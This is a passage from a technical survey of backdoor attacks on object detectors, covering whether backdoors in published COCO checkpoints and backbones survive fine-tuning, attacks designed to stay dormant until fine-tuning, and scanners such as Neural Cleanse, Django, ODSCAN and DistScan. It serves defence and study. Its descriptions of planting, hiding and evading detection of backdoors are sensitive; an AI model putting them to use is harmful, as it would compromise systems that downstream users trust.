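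Dunnett and colleagues tested newer detectors (DINO, FCOS, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5), but fine-tuned them on only 50 or 100 clean images from the traffic sign dataset used to train them. They repeated each test ten times with different images. The success rate of their disappearance attack stayed above 40% in most cases. They describe this as strong performance, but the rate was between about 84% and 98% before fine-tuning, so the attack may have lost half its effect on some detectors.

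Misclassification also remained a serious threat in these tests. The version from *BadDet* generally survived better than the study's own version with the added penalty, except on FCOS. An attack that works better when the model is published may therefore work less well after the user fine-tunes it.

Misclassification survived here but faded in the move from COCO to VOC. The classes stayed the same this time, which fits both Chan and colleagues' explanation and the one based on a new class layer. But this fine-tuning also used far fewer images, 100 rather than 5,000, and no experiment separates the effect of the classes from that of the amount of data.

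### How a backdoor can escape clean training

Fine-tuning changes a weight only if doing so affects the error on the training images. Consider a neuron that responds to the trigger and passes its signal on through a weight *w*. For each image, the gradient that tells training how to adjust *w* is

gradient = *a* × δ

where *a* is the neuron's activation and δ is the error signal that reaches it from the next layer. If the neuron stays inactive on every clean image, *a* is 0 and so is the gradient. Training then leaves *w* alone, however high the learning rate and however many clean images the user has.

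According to *Fine-Pruning* (2018), backdoors in image classifiers survive clean fine-tuning because it does not push the weights of backdoor neurons to change. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) measured how much different parts of a classifier contribute on clean images and found that the parts carrying conventional backdoors contributed very little.

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, including those with no gradient. The effect is usually small. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, an unused weight still has about 95% of its original value after 10,000 steps.

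In practice, backdoors fade more than this simple picture suggests, because the trigger's signal passes through later layers that also process ordinary images. Fine-tuning changes those layers, so they may respond differently to the signal. Some neurons may also respond to both the trigger and ordinary objects, so training on clean images can alter them directly. *Fine-Pruning* describes an attack on classifiers that put the backdoor into such shared neurons to protect it from pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images. Fine-tuning on clean data largely removed that backdoor.

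However, a backdoor that shares neurons with normal detection may not fade during fine-tuning. In *Detector Collapse*, pruning also failed to remove the backdoor, which the paper takes as a sign that the backdoor shared neurons with normal detection. The backdoor still survived fine-tuning on clean images, perhaps because the run used too few of them.

### Conditions that may help or hurt a backdoor

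Several conditions seem to affect whether a backdoor survives, and the evidence is strongest for the attacker's goal. In the only study that tested all four goals, generation survived almost intact on both detectors, disappearance mostly survived, and both kinds of misclassification lost most of their intended effect.

**Overlap between old and new classes** probably helps the attacker, especially in misclassification attacks. If the user's task includes people, the new classification layer must learn to recognize them, and it may then respond to the person-like features that the trigger produces. Attackers already have good reason to target "person", since it is common in COCO and many users want to detect people.

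**Frozen layers** keep whatever part of the backdoor they contain. If the backbone turns the trigger into person-like features, it will still do so after being frozen. When the software replaces the old class layer, any part of the backdoor in that layer is lost, whether or not the backbone is frozen. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the copied layers were frozen for the first 50 epochs, but the backdoor had weakened by the end of the full run. They measured the ASR only before and after the run, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new output layer and how much from unfreezing the copied layers.

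**A higher learning rate** moves the shared weights further at each step, which should make a backdoor more likely to fade. Chan and colleagues used a reduced rate, which may have helped their backdoors survive. But the backdoors in Luo and colleagues' work and in *Detector Collapse* survived short runs at the full training rate, so a higher rate doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will fade.

More clean data gives training more chances to change shared weights, but the amount alone does not predict whether a backdoor survives. Cheng and colleagues' disappearance backdoor kept an attack success rate above 90% after fine-tuning on 21,000 images, while Dunnett and colleagues reported only that most of their backdoors stayed above 40% after 100 or fewer images. The studies used different attacks and detectors, and a small dataset can still change the weights substantially if training repeats it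 many times.

None of the three experiments with a change of dataset varies the amount of freezing, the learning rate or the dataset size on its own, so a team cannot look up a learning rate or a number of images that makes a COCO checkpoint safe.

None of the backdoors in these three experiments was designed to withstand further training, but attackers can design backdoors that do. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes attacks on image backbones that stay hidden until the user fine-tunes the backbone.

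### When the new task drops the attacked class

Suppose the team that wants to detect "helmet" and "bare head" starts from a COCO checkpoint with a backdoor that makes it detect a "person" wherever a small chessboard appears. The new detector has no "person" class, so the original attack has an ASR of zero by definition, but the trigger may still cause other errors.

If the copied layers still turn the chessboard into features of a person, the new class layer may classify them as background, since a person's body is background in this task. It may also classify them as a "bare head" where there is nobody, if they are similar enough to the features of a head. A backdoor that generates hair dryers seems less likely to cause trouble, because a hair dryer's features have little to do with either class.

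A disappearance backdoor that cancels a person's features could also hide that person's head. If the backdoor teaches the detector to treat the trigger as background, as Cheng and colleagues' attack does, it does not depend on the old COCO classes. Disappearance backdoors therefore seem the most likely to survive the change to helmets. A misclassification backdoor would lose its target class, but the fall in mAP on VOC suggests that it might still confuse the detector.

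None of the detector experiments above tests this case. VOC includes the "person" class, Cheng and colleagues reintroduced hair dryers with COCO's validation images, and Ma and colleagues kept all 20 original classes. The runs on a single dataset did not change the task.

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* includes the closest test, but it used image classifiers and distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to imitate an old one's outputs. The paper's own attack uses patterns that also occur in clean images. The backdoor transferred to the student when the distillation images included the target class, but the attack success rate fell to zero when that class was left out.

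That result does not show that a fine-tuned helmet detector would be safe. Distillation passes on only the behaviour that the old network shows on the chosen images, while fine-tuning starts from a copy of its weights. In the same paper, backdoors with conventional triggers worked almost perfectly in the old networks but nearly vanished in the students, because the clean images never activated them. A fine-tuned detector would have started with the weights that encode those backdoors.

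To test the helmet case properly, researchers would need to fine-tune a clean and a backdoored COCO checkpoint on the same building-site images, then run both detectors on new images with and without the trigger. They would also need to count every extra false box, missed head and wrong class. If they counted only the error the attacker originally intended, the backdoor would seem to have disappeared even if the trigger still made the detector useless.

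### Current detectors and unfamiliar images

Recent attack papers have mostly not tested whether downstream models inherit the backdoor. In their main experiments on DETR, Liu and colleagues measured the attack in the poisoned model without first fine-tuning it on clean data. Dunnett and colleagues did fine-tune DINO in 2026, but only on more images of the same traffic signs.

These experiments therefore don't cover fine-tuning a backdoored COCO checkpoint on a new task for YOLO11, YOLO26, DINO or RT-DETR (a faster relative of DETR). The older results may not apply to these detectors. DINO, for example, pairs each object with a single prediction during training, and Dunnett and colleagues think this is why it learns to suppress the correct class more easily than Faster R-CNN or FCOS. The same difference could affect how quickly training on clean data restores the correct class.

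The experiments are also limited to everyday photographs, since COCO and VOC both show people, cars and household objects from ordinary viewpoints. Aerial images show objects from above, often only a few pixels wide, while X-rays have no colour and contain none of COCO's usual scenes. Fine-tuning has to change a detector more for it to work on such images, which could disrupt the backdoor. But it may still not correct neurons that respond only to the trigger, because an X-ray is even less likely than an everyday photograph to contain a chessboard or a blue T-shirt.

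*Dynamic Mask-Based Backdoor Attack Against Vision AI Models* (2026) shows that a YOLOv7 mushroom detector can contain a backdoor. The attacker trained that detector for the victim and planted the backdoor directly, so the result does not show whether a backdoor in a COCO checkpoint would survive fine-tuning on mushroom images.

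## Backdoors inherited from the backbone

A backdoor can also reach a COCO checkpoint through its ImageNet backbone. It then has to survive the publisher's COCO training, the product team's fine-tuning, and the change of task from labeling whole images to finding the objects in them.

In the experiments so far, this change of task stopped ordinary backdoors almost completely. An attack designed for the change survived it, but lost most of its effectiveness when researchers also trained the backbone. No experiment described here tracked a single backdoor through both rounds of training.

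### Why a classifier's backdoor rarely reaches a detector

An attacker might paste a small patch onto some ImageNet photographs and label them "banana". A classifier gives each photograph a single label, so it only has to learn to label photographs with the patch "banana". It can rely on the patch and the rest of the scene together.

To build a detector on this backbone, developers replace the old class layer with a new head and train it on clean images. The head scores each region of the image separately. The attack works only if the features at the patch resemble a banana's closely enough for the head to predict a box there, and the poisoned training did not require that resemblance.

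In *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) planted several known backdoors in ResNet-50, a common backbone, while training it to classify ImageNet photographs. They then built Faster R-CNN detectors on the backdoored backbones and counted how often the trigger produced a false "banana" box. The table compares some of these backdoors with their own attack, Pre-trained Trojan.

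| Backdoor | Share of training images altered | ASR, classifier | ASR, detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a patch) | 10% | 99.99% | 0.03% |
| Blended (a faint picture over the image) | 10% | 99.99% | 9.37% |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 10% | 96.44% | 0.00% |
| Pre-trained Trojan (a textured patch) | 0.1% | 100% | 88.20% |

BadNets is the fairest comparison because Blended and WaNet change the whole image, which leaves no obvious place for the false box. The detectors in this test also used ImageNet photographs, so a change of dataset cannot explain why the BadNets backdoor failed.

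### An attack built for the change of task

Pre-trained Trojan differs from the older attacks in its trigger and in how the backbone learns it.

The trigger takes its texture from the target class. A classifier and a detector need different high-level features, but both use low-level ones such as colour and texture. Liu and colleagues therefore took a cartoon, such as Hello Kitty, and trained a small network to redraw it with the texture of bananas. This is style transfer, a technique that artists use to give a photograph the look of a painting. It minimizes two differences at once:

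loss = content difference + α × style difference

The content term keeps the cartoon's shapes. The style term compares which features tend to occur together in the trigger and in real pictures of the target class. It averages over all positions, which discards the layout and leaves the texture. With zebras as the target, the detector's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 14.8% to 91.4% when the attacker used 40 example pictures instead of five.

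Liu and colleagues also trained the backbone on the trigger without a background. They placed it on blank white images at random sizes and positions and labelled these "banana", so the trigger was the only thing to learn. The attack success rate (ASR) in the detector was 88.2% after training on these images, but only 20.4% when they pasted the same textured trigger onto ordinary photographs instead.

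The attack also worked when the detector was trained on COCO images. The attack success rate was 99.0% for bananas, 93.8% for umbrellas, 87.5% for oranges and 86.6% for zebras. The backdoored detector was slightly more accurate on clean images than the detector without a backdoor.

The trigger was 80 pixels wide and covered about 3.5% of a test image. With a 40-pixel trigger, the attack success rate on ImageNet detection fell to 42.1%. A sticker would therefore have to be fairly large or close to the camera.

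One might wonder whether a banana-textured patch would fool an honest detector anyway. Liu and colleagues give no such control for their main tests. They do give one for a larger backbone, ViTAEv2-B, where a clean detector reported the target in only 0.7% of cases. (They also list an ASR of 100% for the clean classifier in that test, which is either a misprint or a sign that the texture alone fools classifiers.)

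Someone who poisoned ImageNet this way would run some risk of discovery. The 1,300 white images the attack needs are a small share of ImageNet's nearly 1.3 million, but each class has only about 1,300 images, so roughly half of the "banana" folder would show the same cartoon on a white background. A malicious publisher of backbones would not run this risk. Code for the attack is public, according to the journal version of *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition* (2025).

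### What happens when the backbone is trained too

The high success rates all come from detectors with a frozen backbone. Liu and colleagues trained only the rest of the detector, on a tenth of the available images, which is close to the best case for an attacker.

Liu and colleagues also tried training the backbone as a defence, starting from the ImageNet detector with an ASR of 88.2%. They trained the last one, two or three of ResNet-50's five stages on clean images. After six epochs, the ASR had fallen below 20%. Accuracy on clean images also improved, so a team would have good reason to do this even if it wasn't worried about backdoors. They suspect that the backdoor shares many neurons with ordinary recognition, which would explain why clean training disturbs it.

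In a closing statement, they write that full fine-tuning removes the backdoor. But the closest experiment they describe kept the first two stages frozen and left an ASR of 10% to 20% in some runs, far above the 0.03% for BadNets. Even that rate could matter in video, where a camera records the same sticker in many frames and a false object in a few of them may be enough to make a vehicle brake.

Most publishers of COCO checkpoints train at least part of the backbone, and they use all of COCO rather than a tenth of it. A backdoor of this kind would therefore probably be weak by the time a product team downloads the detector. The risk is greater for a team that builds its own detector on a frozen backbone.

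Planting the backdoor in a finished model also gave weaker results. Liu and colleagues took clean copies of two larger backbones, ViTAEv2-B and ViTAEv2-H, and briefly trained them on a small set of images that included the trigger, as someone preparing a lookalike upload might. The ASR in COCO detectors was 52.9% and 55.6%. With ViTAEv2-B, mAP on clean images fell from 54.6 to 50.1, a drop that a user with a reference score could notice. In two systems that locate cars in three dimensions from a single camera, the ASR was only 10% to 12%.

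### Backbones that learn without labels

Many newer backbones are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels. In one common method, the network (often called an encoder) learns to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. An attacker can still train the encoder to produce misleading features, even though there are no labels to falsify.

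Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed how. The attacker starts with a clean encoder and one picture of the target class, such as a truck, and then trains a copy to minimize

loss = −s(triggered image, truck) − s(truck, truck in clean encoder) − s(clean image, same image in clean encoder)

where s is the cosine similarity of the features, averaged over many images. The first term makes any image with the trigger resemble the truck. The other two keep the features of the truck and of ordinary images as they were, so that a classifier built on the encoder still works normally.

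Jia and colleagues used the encoder as a fixed feature extractor and trained only a small classifier on top. In six tests on small images, 95.0% to 99.7% of triggered images received the attacker's class. The attack success rate depended heavily on the attacker's choice of picture, and it fell to 11.6% and 0.2% with pictures of two other trucks, because the attack works only if the classifier recognizes the attacker's picture correctly.

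Like BadNets, BadEncoder failed against object detectors. Liu and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet without labels. The ASR was 73.7% for ImageNet classification and 0.40% for a COCO detector. A version of Pre-trained Trojan for unlabelled training reached 98.4% for classification and 37.6% for detection. The detection ASR is much higher than BadEncoder's, but well below the 99.0% for the same target class with a backbone trained on labelled data. The backbone was again frozen.

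Wang, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *SSL-OTA*, trained every layer of the detector on partly poisoned data. They compared two attacks meant to make the detector label a "person" as a "dog" when a trigger is present. The simpler one poisons 0.5% of the victim's fine-tuning data and leaves the encoder alone. The other poisons the same data and also supplies a backdoored encoder. To make that encoder, the attacker builds a complete detector, plants the backdoor in it and extracts the encoder, so the backdoor does not have to transfer from classification to detection.

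On PASCAL VOC 2007, the backdoored encoder raised the attack success rate from 72.6% to 86.6%. On COCO, it made almost no difference (70.0% versus 70.3% on one detector, 70.5% versus 71.6% on another). Most of the effect therefore came from the poisoned fine-tuning data. The encoder could still help an attacker who can poison only a few images, since the combined attack reached 74.8% with 0.1% of the data poisoned. Wang and colleagues never fine-tuned the backdoored encoder on clean data alone, so the experiment does not show what a team with clean images would inherit.

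### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

An attacker may prefer a backdoor that does nothing in the published file. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) described an early version for classifiers, called a latent backdoor. The attacker picks a class that the published model does not have but that users are likely to add, such as a particular traffic sign. The attacker temporarily adds this class, trains the backdoor to target it, and then removes the class from the final layer. The trigger then has no effect until a user adds the class during ordinary fine-tuning.

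The attack relied on the user freezing the layers that contain the backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* reports that the attack success rate drops from 99% to 0% when users train all layers.

A more recent attack, *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), also needs a frozen backbone. It targets prompt learning, in which the user leaves the backbone unchanged and trains only a border of pixels to put around each image. The attacker repeatedly imitates this step and adjusts the backbone so that the trigger works only with such a border. With a ResNet-50 backbone and ten classes of small images, the ASR was 98.66%. Help Net Security reports that in one test without the border, it was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model. Few teams adapt COCO detectors this way, and Yang and colleagues tested only classification.

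*Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026) is more relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, because its attack survives the user training the whole network on clean images. The attacker first simulates several users' fine-tuning runs and searches for a faint pattern that will work afterwards. The attacker then trains the backbone on both the backdoor and the task users are expected to have, and suppresses the response to the pattern before publishing the file. The next table shows the average ASR before and after the user's clean fine-tuning.

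| Backbone | User's task | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | House numbers (10 classes) | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Land seen from above (45 classes) | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| CLIP | Land seen from above (45 classes) | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| ResNet-50 | Tissue samples (2 classes) | 57.6% | 97.8% |
| CLIP | Tissue samples (2 classes) | 12.9% | 73.3% |

CLIP is an image encoder that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions. The figures for tissue samples look worse than they are, because about half of the test images already belonged to the attacker's class. The figures for land images are more informative. Before fine-tuning, the ResNet-50 model recognized only about 2% of the clean land images, no better than chance, so a user could not have meaningfully tested it on that task.

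A backdoor seems to survive fine-tuning better when the model learns the user's task alongside it. Among ResNet-50 models with similarly strong backdoors, those that were better at the task before the hiding step tended to keep a higher ASR after fine-tuning. This is likely because the backdoor then uses the same features as the task, and fine-tuning preserves those features.

The attacker has to guess the user's task fairly well. A backdoor prepared with one collection of land images still reached an ASR of 94.1% with ResNet-50 when the user fine-tuned on a different collection. But when the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user trained on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of predictions to the target, even though both tasks have the same ten classes. The attack also failed when the user's data included correctly labelled copies of all the images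 the attacker had poisoned.

All of these tasks were image classification. *Poison-then-Hide* does not test an object detector, so it is unknown whether a hidden backdoor would survive the change of task that stopped BadNets and BadEncoder. The trigger would also be hard for an attacker to reproduce in front of a camera, because it is a barely visible change across the whole image.

Someone who attacks the backbone of a future COCO detector has less to guess than the attacker in these tests. COCO is public, so the attacker knows the classes and can rehearse the publisher's training on the same images. The attacker would do better to poison other photographs, though, because the publisher would train the network on the correctly labelled COCO originals. A backdoor that became active during COCO training would still have to survive the product team's fine-tuning, like any other backdoor in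 a checkpoint. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that an object generation attack would be the most likely to survive.

### Testing before and after fine-tuning

The main consequence for users is that a clean scan of the downloaded file does not show that the detector built from it is free of backdoors. Scanners look for suspicious responses, and a dormant backdoor may not produce any until training activates it. An encoder on its own is also harder to scan. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) points out that many scanners search for a trigger one class at a time, and an encoder has no classes.

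A team should therefore test the downloaded checkpoint, which may save it from training on a bad file, and later test the exact weights that go into the product before using them. If the team retrains the detector on new images, it should repeat the second test. In one experiment in *Poison-then-Hide*, removing inactive neurons from a fine-tuned model cut the ASR to 20%, but further training on clean images brought it back up to 48%.

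Testing after fine-tuning can also miss a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Neural Cleanse, a well-known scanner for classifiers, flagged only one of five fine-tuned models, and it identified the wrong classes in that one.

### Choosing a backbone

Someone who downloads a COCO checkpoint gets its backbone too, because replacing the backbone means training the detector on COCO again. The configuration file or model card often names the backbone, and a checkpoint that also documents where the backbone's weights came from is preferable. A team that builds its own detector can choose the backbone directly, and has to decide whether to freeze it or train it.

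Freezing is a realistic option for current models. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large self-supervised backbone that, when frozen, reached results competitive with the best object detectors. *Unlocking the Potential of Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) keeps DINOv3 frozen and trains small added modules for each task. Freezing also helps security because the team can check the backbone in the finished product against the official release at any time. However, a backdoor in the official release would stay intact too. Pre-trained Trojan was by far the most successful with a frozen backbone.

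Training the backbone sometimes gives much better results than freezing it. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) used DINOv3 to reconstruct the missing parts of fossil leaves. With a frozen backbone, the system completed each leaf with a generic rounded outline, and it recovered the individual leaf's edges only after all layers were trained. Such training would probably weaken most backdoors not designed to withstand it, but it could also activate a dormant one.

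A team could also train a backbone from scratch instead of getting one from an outside supplier. This takes a lot of data and computing power, and poisoned training images could still introduce a backdoor.

If the team has an official backbone file with a verified hash, it can reasonably choose between freezing and training the backbone based on accuracy. If the backbone's origin is doubtful, freezing it is the worst choice, because an attacker's weights would go into the product unchanged. Training all layers would help against the older attacks but not reliably against one like *Poison-then-Hide*, so switching to a backbone with a known origin is safer than trying to remove a backdoor by training.

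## Scanning a checkpoint for a hidden trigger

A team scanning a downloaded checkpoint usually has to work from the weights and some clean images, without knowing what a trigger might look like. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which the paper calls trojans. The programme's teams mostly used trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave, or weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model on images. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power, but its performance held up better as the models grew.

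### Neural Cleanse and the search for a small patch

Most trigger inversion methods build on Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign clean images to that class, then checks whether one class needs an unusually small patch. Suppose an attacker has taught a road-sign classifier to label anything with a small yellow square "speed limit". Someone would have to change much of each image to get them all labeled "stop", but adding a small square is enough for "speed limit".

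The patch consists of a pattern *p*, which holds the colours, and a mask *m*, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 to 1. The patched version of an image *x* is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each candidate class *t*, the search adjusts *m* and *p* to minimize

average loss(x′, t) + β × (sum of all values in m)

The loss is low when the classifier assigns the patched images to class *t*. The sum penalizes large patches, and β sets the balance between the loss and this penalty. The method uses gradient descent, as in training, but updates the patch and keeps the network's weights fixed.

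Suppose the patches for seven classes have sizes of 20, 82, 90, 95, 100, 104 and 112. The median is 95, and the median distance from it is 9. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction, which gives 13.3. The smallest patch is 75 below the median, so its score is 75 divided by 13.3, or 5.6. Any score above 2 counts as an outlier, so the scanner flags the model and reports the class with the smallest patch. None of the other patches scores above 1.3.

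### Why the search fails on detectors

A detector has far more outputs than a classifier. SSD, an older one-stage detector used in most of these tests, produces 8,732 boxes per image, and the software then discards nearly all of them. Gradient descent cannot optimize through this keep-or-discard step, so scanners work on the raw boxes and must choose which ones the patch should change.

Averaging over every box that overlaps the object well sends the search for a trigger in the wrong direction. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) compared a backdoored detector's raw boxes for an object with and without the real trigger on it. The trigger changed only about ten of the 84 boxes around the object, but the attack still worked because one remaining box with the wrong class is enough. In an average over all 84, the boxes that never change outweigh the few that matter.

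With disappearance attacks, by contrast, the average loss can be low even if the patch does nothing, because most boxes near the object may already count as background without the trigger. In one backdoored model, 85% of them did. In a Faster R-CNN, the loss fell below 0.1 although the patch had not hidden a single object.

The number of class combinations is another obstacle. A backdoor may make the detector mislabel only one class (the victim class) as one other (the target class), and COCO's 80 classes allow 80 × 79 = 6,320 such pairs. In *ODSCAN*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) adapted Neural Cleanse to detectors trained on COCO. (This is not the Cheng group behind the clean-label attack.) The adapted method took about 120 hours per SSD model and 167 hours per Faster R-CNN, and was right 54% and 57% of the time, respectively, when guessing would have given 50%.

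### Django: focusing on boxes that are about to change

Django first shortens the list of class pairs using clean images, because poisoning often leaves a trace even when the trigger is absent. For example, a detector trained to label cars as "person" when a trigger is present may also give "person" slightly more probability on ordinary cars. Django records the five likeliest classes for each raw box and keeps a pair if the target class appears often enough. On COCO, this cut the 6,320 pairs to about 93 on average. In tests on three datasets, the shortlist included the true pair for more than 88% of the backdoored models.

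For each remaining pair, Django searches for a patch but weights the boxes unequally. Leaving out an exponent, the loss for one box is

loss = −IoU × g(p) × log(p)

where IoU measures the overlap with the object, *p* is the box's current probability for the target class, and *g* is a bell curve. The curve's peak starts at a probability of 0.1 and moves upwards during the search. Boxes near the peak count most, because a slightly better patch could flip them. Boxes that have already flipped count less, as do those that barely respond.

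Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from TrojAI, 68 of which had a backdoor. Their published rates correspond to finding 61 of the 68 backdoored models and wrongly flagging 6 of the 100 clean ones. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Shen and colleagues chose the decision thresholds that gave the best accuracy on the test models.

The main tests of Django covered only misclassification and disappearance backdoors. In a smaller test on object generation, its AUC was 0.80. AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This weakness matters for inherited backdoors because object-generation backdoors survived fine-tuning best in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

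### ODSCAN: using the detector's structure

ODSCAN treats "background" as one more class. A disappearance attack then changes an object's class to background, and a generation attack changes background to an object class, so one four-step search procedure can handle both.

1. **Choose the pairs.** ODSCAN pastes random patches on or near objects of each class and records which other classes gain probability. It keeps the five pairs with the highest values.
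2. **Find the vulnerable boxes.** For each pair, it first optimizes a patch against all the boxes near the object. After about 20 rounds, some boxes stand out with a slightly higher probability for the target class. ODSCAN then weights each box by that probability, so the search increasingly concentrates on the boxes that respond.
3. **Restrict the shape.** Some backdoors respond only to one exact shape, because the attacker also trained the model to ignore similar ones. ODSCAN therefore searches within polygons defined by eight adjustable numbers, inside a square about 6% as wide as the image.
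4. **Check the result.** ODSCAN flags the model if the patch works on at least 60% of images and the detector reports the target class with a confidence of at least 0.8.

ODSCAN includes a confidence check because detectors trained without a backdoor also have weak spots. Cheng and colleagues found a patch that changed a clean model's predicted class for 60% of the objects, partly because the two signs looked alike and the patch covered part of one. In a test with 12 clean and 12 backdoored models, ODSCAN wrongly flagged four clean models without the confidence check and one with it.

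The search depends heavily on a good guess about the trigger's size. On the same set of models, ODSCAN found 11 of the 12 backdoors with its usual square, but only three with a square a quarter of the image's width.

The next table compares the scanners on COCO detectors from TrojAI.

| Scanner | Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, adapted | SSD | 36.1% | 27.8% | 120 hours |
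| Neural Cleanse, adapted | Faster R-CNN | 16.7% | 2.8% | 167 hours |
| Django | SSD | 88.9% | 2.8% | 25 minutes |
| ODSCAN | SSD | 94.4% | 5.6% | 4 minutes |
| ODSCAN | Faster R-CNN | 100% | 0% | 7 minutes |

Across all datasets and detectors, ODSCAN found 95.35% of the backdoored models and flagged 5.88% of the clean ones. It was weakest on object generation, where it found 14 of 16.

### The TrojAI test sets

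Researchers can measure these rates only because NIST trained hundreds of detectors for the TrojAI programme and recorded which ones had a backdoor. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) contains 144 detectors trained on COCO, half of them poisoned, and a companion set has another 144 with the same split. Together they made up round 10, the TrojAI round closest to the situation of someone who downloads a COCO checkpoint. The models were SSD and Faster R-CNN, and the backdoors made a detector misclassify objects or miss them.

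Teams submitted scanners as software, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen. Each scanner had ten minutes per model. Neural Cleanse would have needed days, and even Django would have been too slow on the COCO detectors.

Round 13 followed in 2023, and NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes its 128 training models and two hidden sets of 192. The images were aerial photographs and street scenes with artificial traffic signs pasted onto them. NIST added DETR to the other two designs and introduced backdoors that make a detector report an object that isn't there or shift a box to one side. Some triggers worked only if they had the right colour, texture, shape or position.

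Reese and colleagues attribute the best AUC in round 10, 0.963, to a customized version of ODSCAN. The standard version came second with 0.951. In round 13, ODSCAN reached 0.926 and the best competing entry reached 0.763. Cheng and colleagues had set ODSCAN's thresholds using the public training models, so these hidden tests are better evidence than the rates in the table above. The later rounds that Reese and colleagues list covered other kinds of AI, including language models.

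NIST's *Results* page warns that the leaderboard scores apply only to that dataset and do not indicate a scanner's general quality. For instance, according to Shen and colleagues, the triggers in the training models covered at most 0.7% of the image, far less than a T-shirt on someone near the camera.

### Learning from models with known backdoors

Another way to scan is to train a second model, called a meta-classifier, on many detectors that are known to be clean or backdoored. MNTD feeds each detector optimized inputs and learns to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. Universal litmus patterns (ULP) work similarly. A method based on matrix factorization (MF) uses the weights directly. Once trained, a meta-classifier takes only seconds to scan each model.

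Results on COCO detectors were moderate. Cheng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.727 on SSD and 0.906 on Faster R-CNN for MNTD, and 0.607 on SSD and 0.714 on Faster R-CNN for ULP. Shen and colleagues got 0.81 for MNTD on SSD and 0.82 for MF. The difference between the two MNTD figures on SSD shows how much results can vary with so few models. On artificial traffic signs, where each detector had learned a different set of classes, the meta-classifiers often did little better than guessing and sometimes did worse.

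Meta-classifiers also need many example models that resemble the model under test. To check a YOLO26 checkpoint this way, a team would first have to train dozens of clean and backdoored YOLO26 detectors. The attacker could still use a kind of backdoor that none of those detectors contains.

### Attacks that affect every class

The main objection to Django and ODSCAN is that they look for one victim class turning into one target class. The global misclassification attack from *BadDet* changes the class of every object in the image, and the attacks in *Detector Collapse* hide every object or fill the image with false objects of many classes. These attacks may not make any single pair of classes stand out when the scanner makes its shortlist.

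Cheng and colleagues argue that a trigger affecting every class also affects whichever class the scanner picks. They trained 30 detectors with the global attack on artificial traffic signs, and ODSCAN found 29 of them without flagging any of 30 clean ones. But *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on COCO and PASCAL VOC, ODSCAN missed all 72 detectors with the global attack and all 144 with attacks from *Detector Collapse*.

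They attribute this to ODSCAN's reliance on a specific pair of classes and to its searching only for single-colour patches. The colour explanation does not fit the published method well, since Cheng and colleagues show ODSCAN recovering a patterned traffic sign, although they gave ODSCAN the target class in that test. The datasets and settings could also explain some of the difference, and neither paper separates these causes.

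Wang and colleagues' own scanner, DistScan, examines the classes of a detector's raw boxes instead of searching for a trigger. These boxes tend to reflect how common each class was in training. If poisoning has made the detector report "person" too readily, "person" will be too common among the raw boxes even on clean images.

DistScan runs the detector on clean images and counts the classes of all raw boxes with a confidence of at least 0.0005, before non-maximum suppression removes any. It then compares these shares with those in the training labels, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence:

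JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P and Q are the two sets of shares, M is their average, and KL(P, M) is the sum over all classes of P × log(P/M). Suppose 60% of the training labels are people and 40% are cars. If 62% of the raw boxes are people, the divergence is about 0.0002. If 80% are people, it is about 0.024. DistScan flags the model when the divergence exceeds a threshold.

The table shows the results on COCO, with 18 backdoored and 18 clean models in each test.

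| Attack | Detector | Found by DistScan | Clean models flagged by DistScan | Found by ODSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of false objects | YOLOv5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flood of false objects | Faster R-CNN | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| All objects disappear | YOLOv5 | 100% | 5.6% | 0% |
| All objects disappear | Faster R-CNN | 88.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Global misclassification | YOLOv5 | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Global misclassification | Faster R-CNN | 100% | 0% | 0% |

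Module inconsistency analysis, which compares two parts of a Faster R-CNN, did much worse than DistScan on most of these attacks.

DistScan seems to resolve the objection, but it would probably be less accurate in real scans than in its tests. Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best accuracy on the test models, apparently a separate one for each attack, but a user wouldn't know which attack to expect. They also included only backdoors strong enough to push mAP on triggered images below 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1). In a further test on PASCAL VOC, which covered the other three *BadDet* attacks and added YOLOv8 and DETR, DistScan's average AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. ODSCAN may therefore work less well on unfamiliar detectors than its original results suggest, even when the attack has a specific target.

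An attacker who controls training could try to evade DistScan by keeping the class shares normal on clean images. The experiments did not include such an attack.

### Why most flagged files are probably clean

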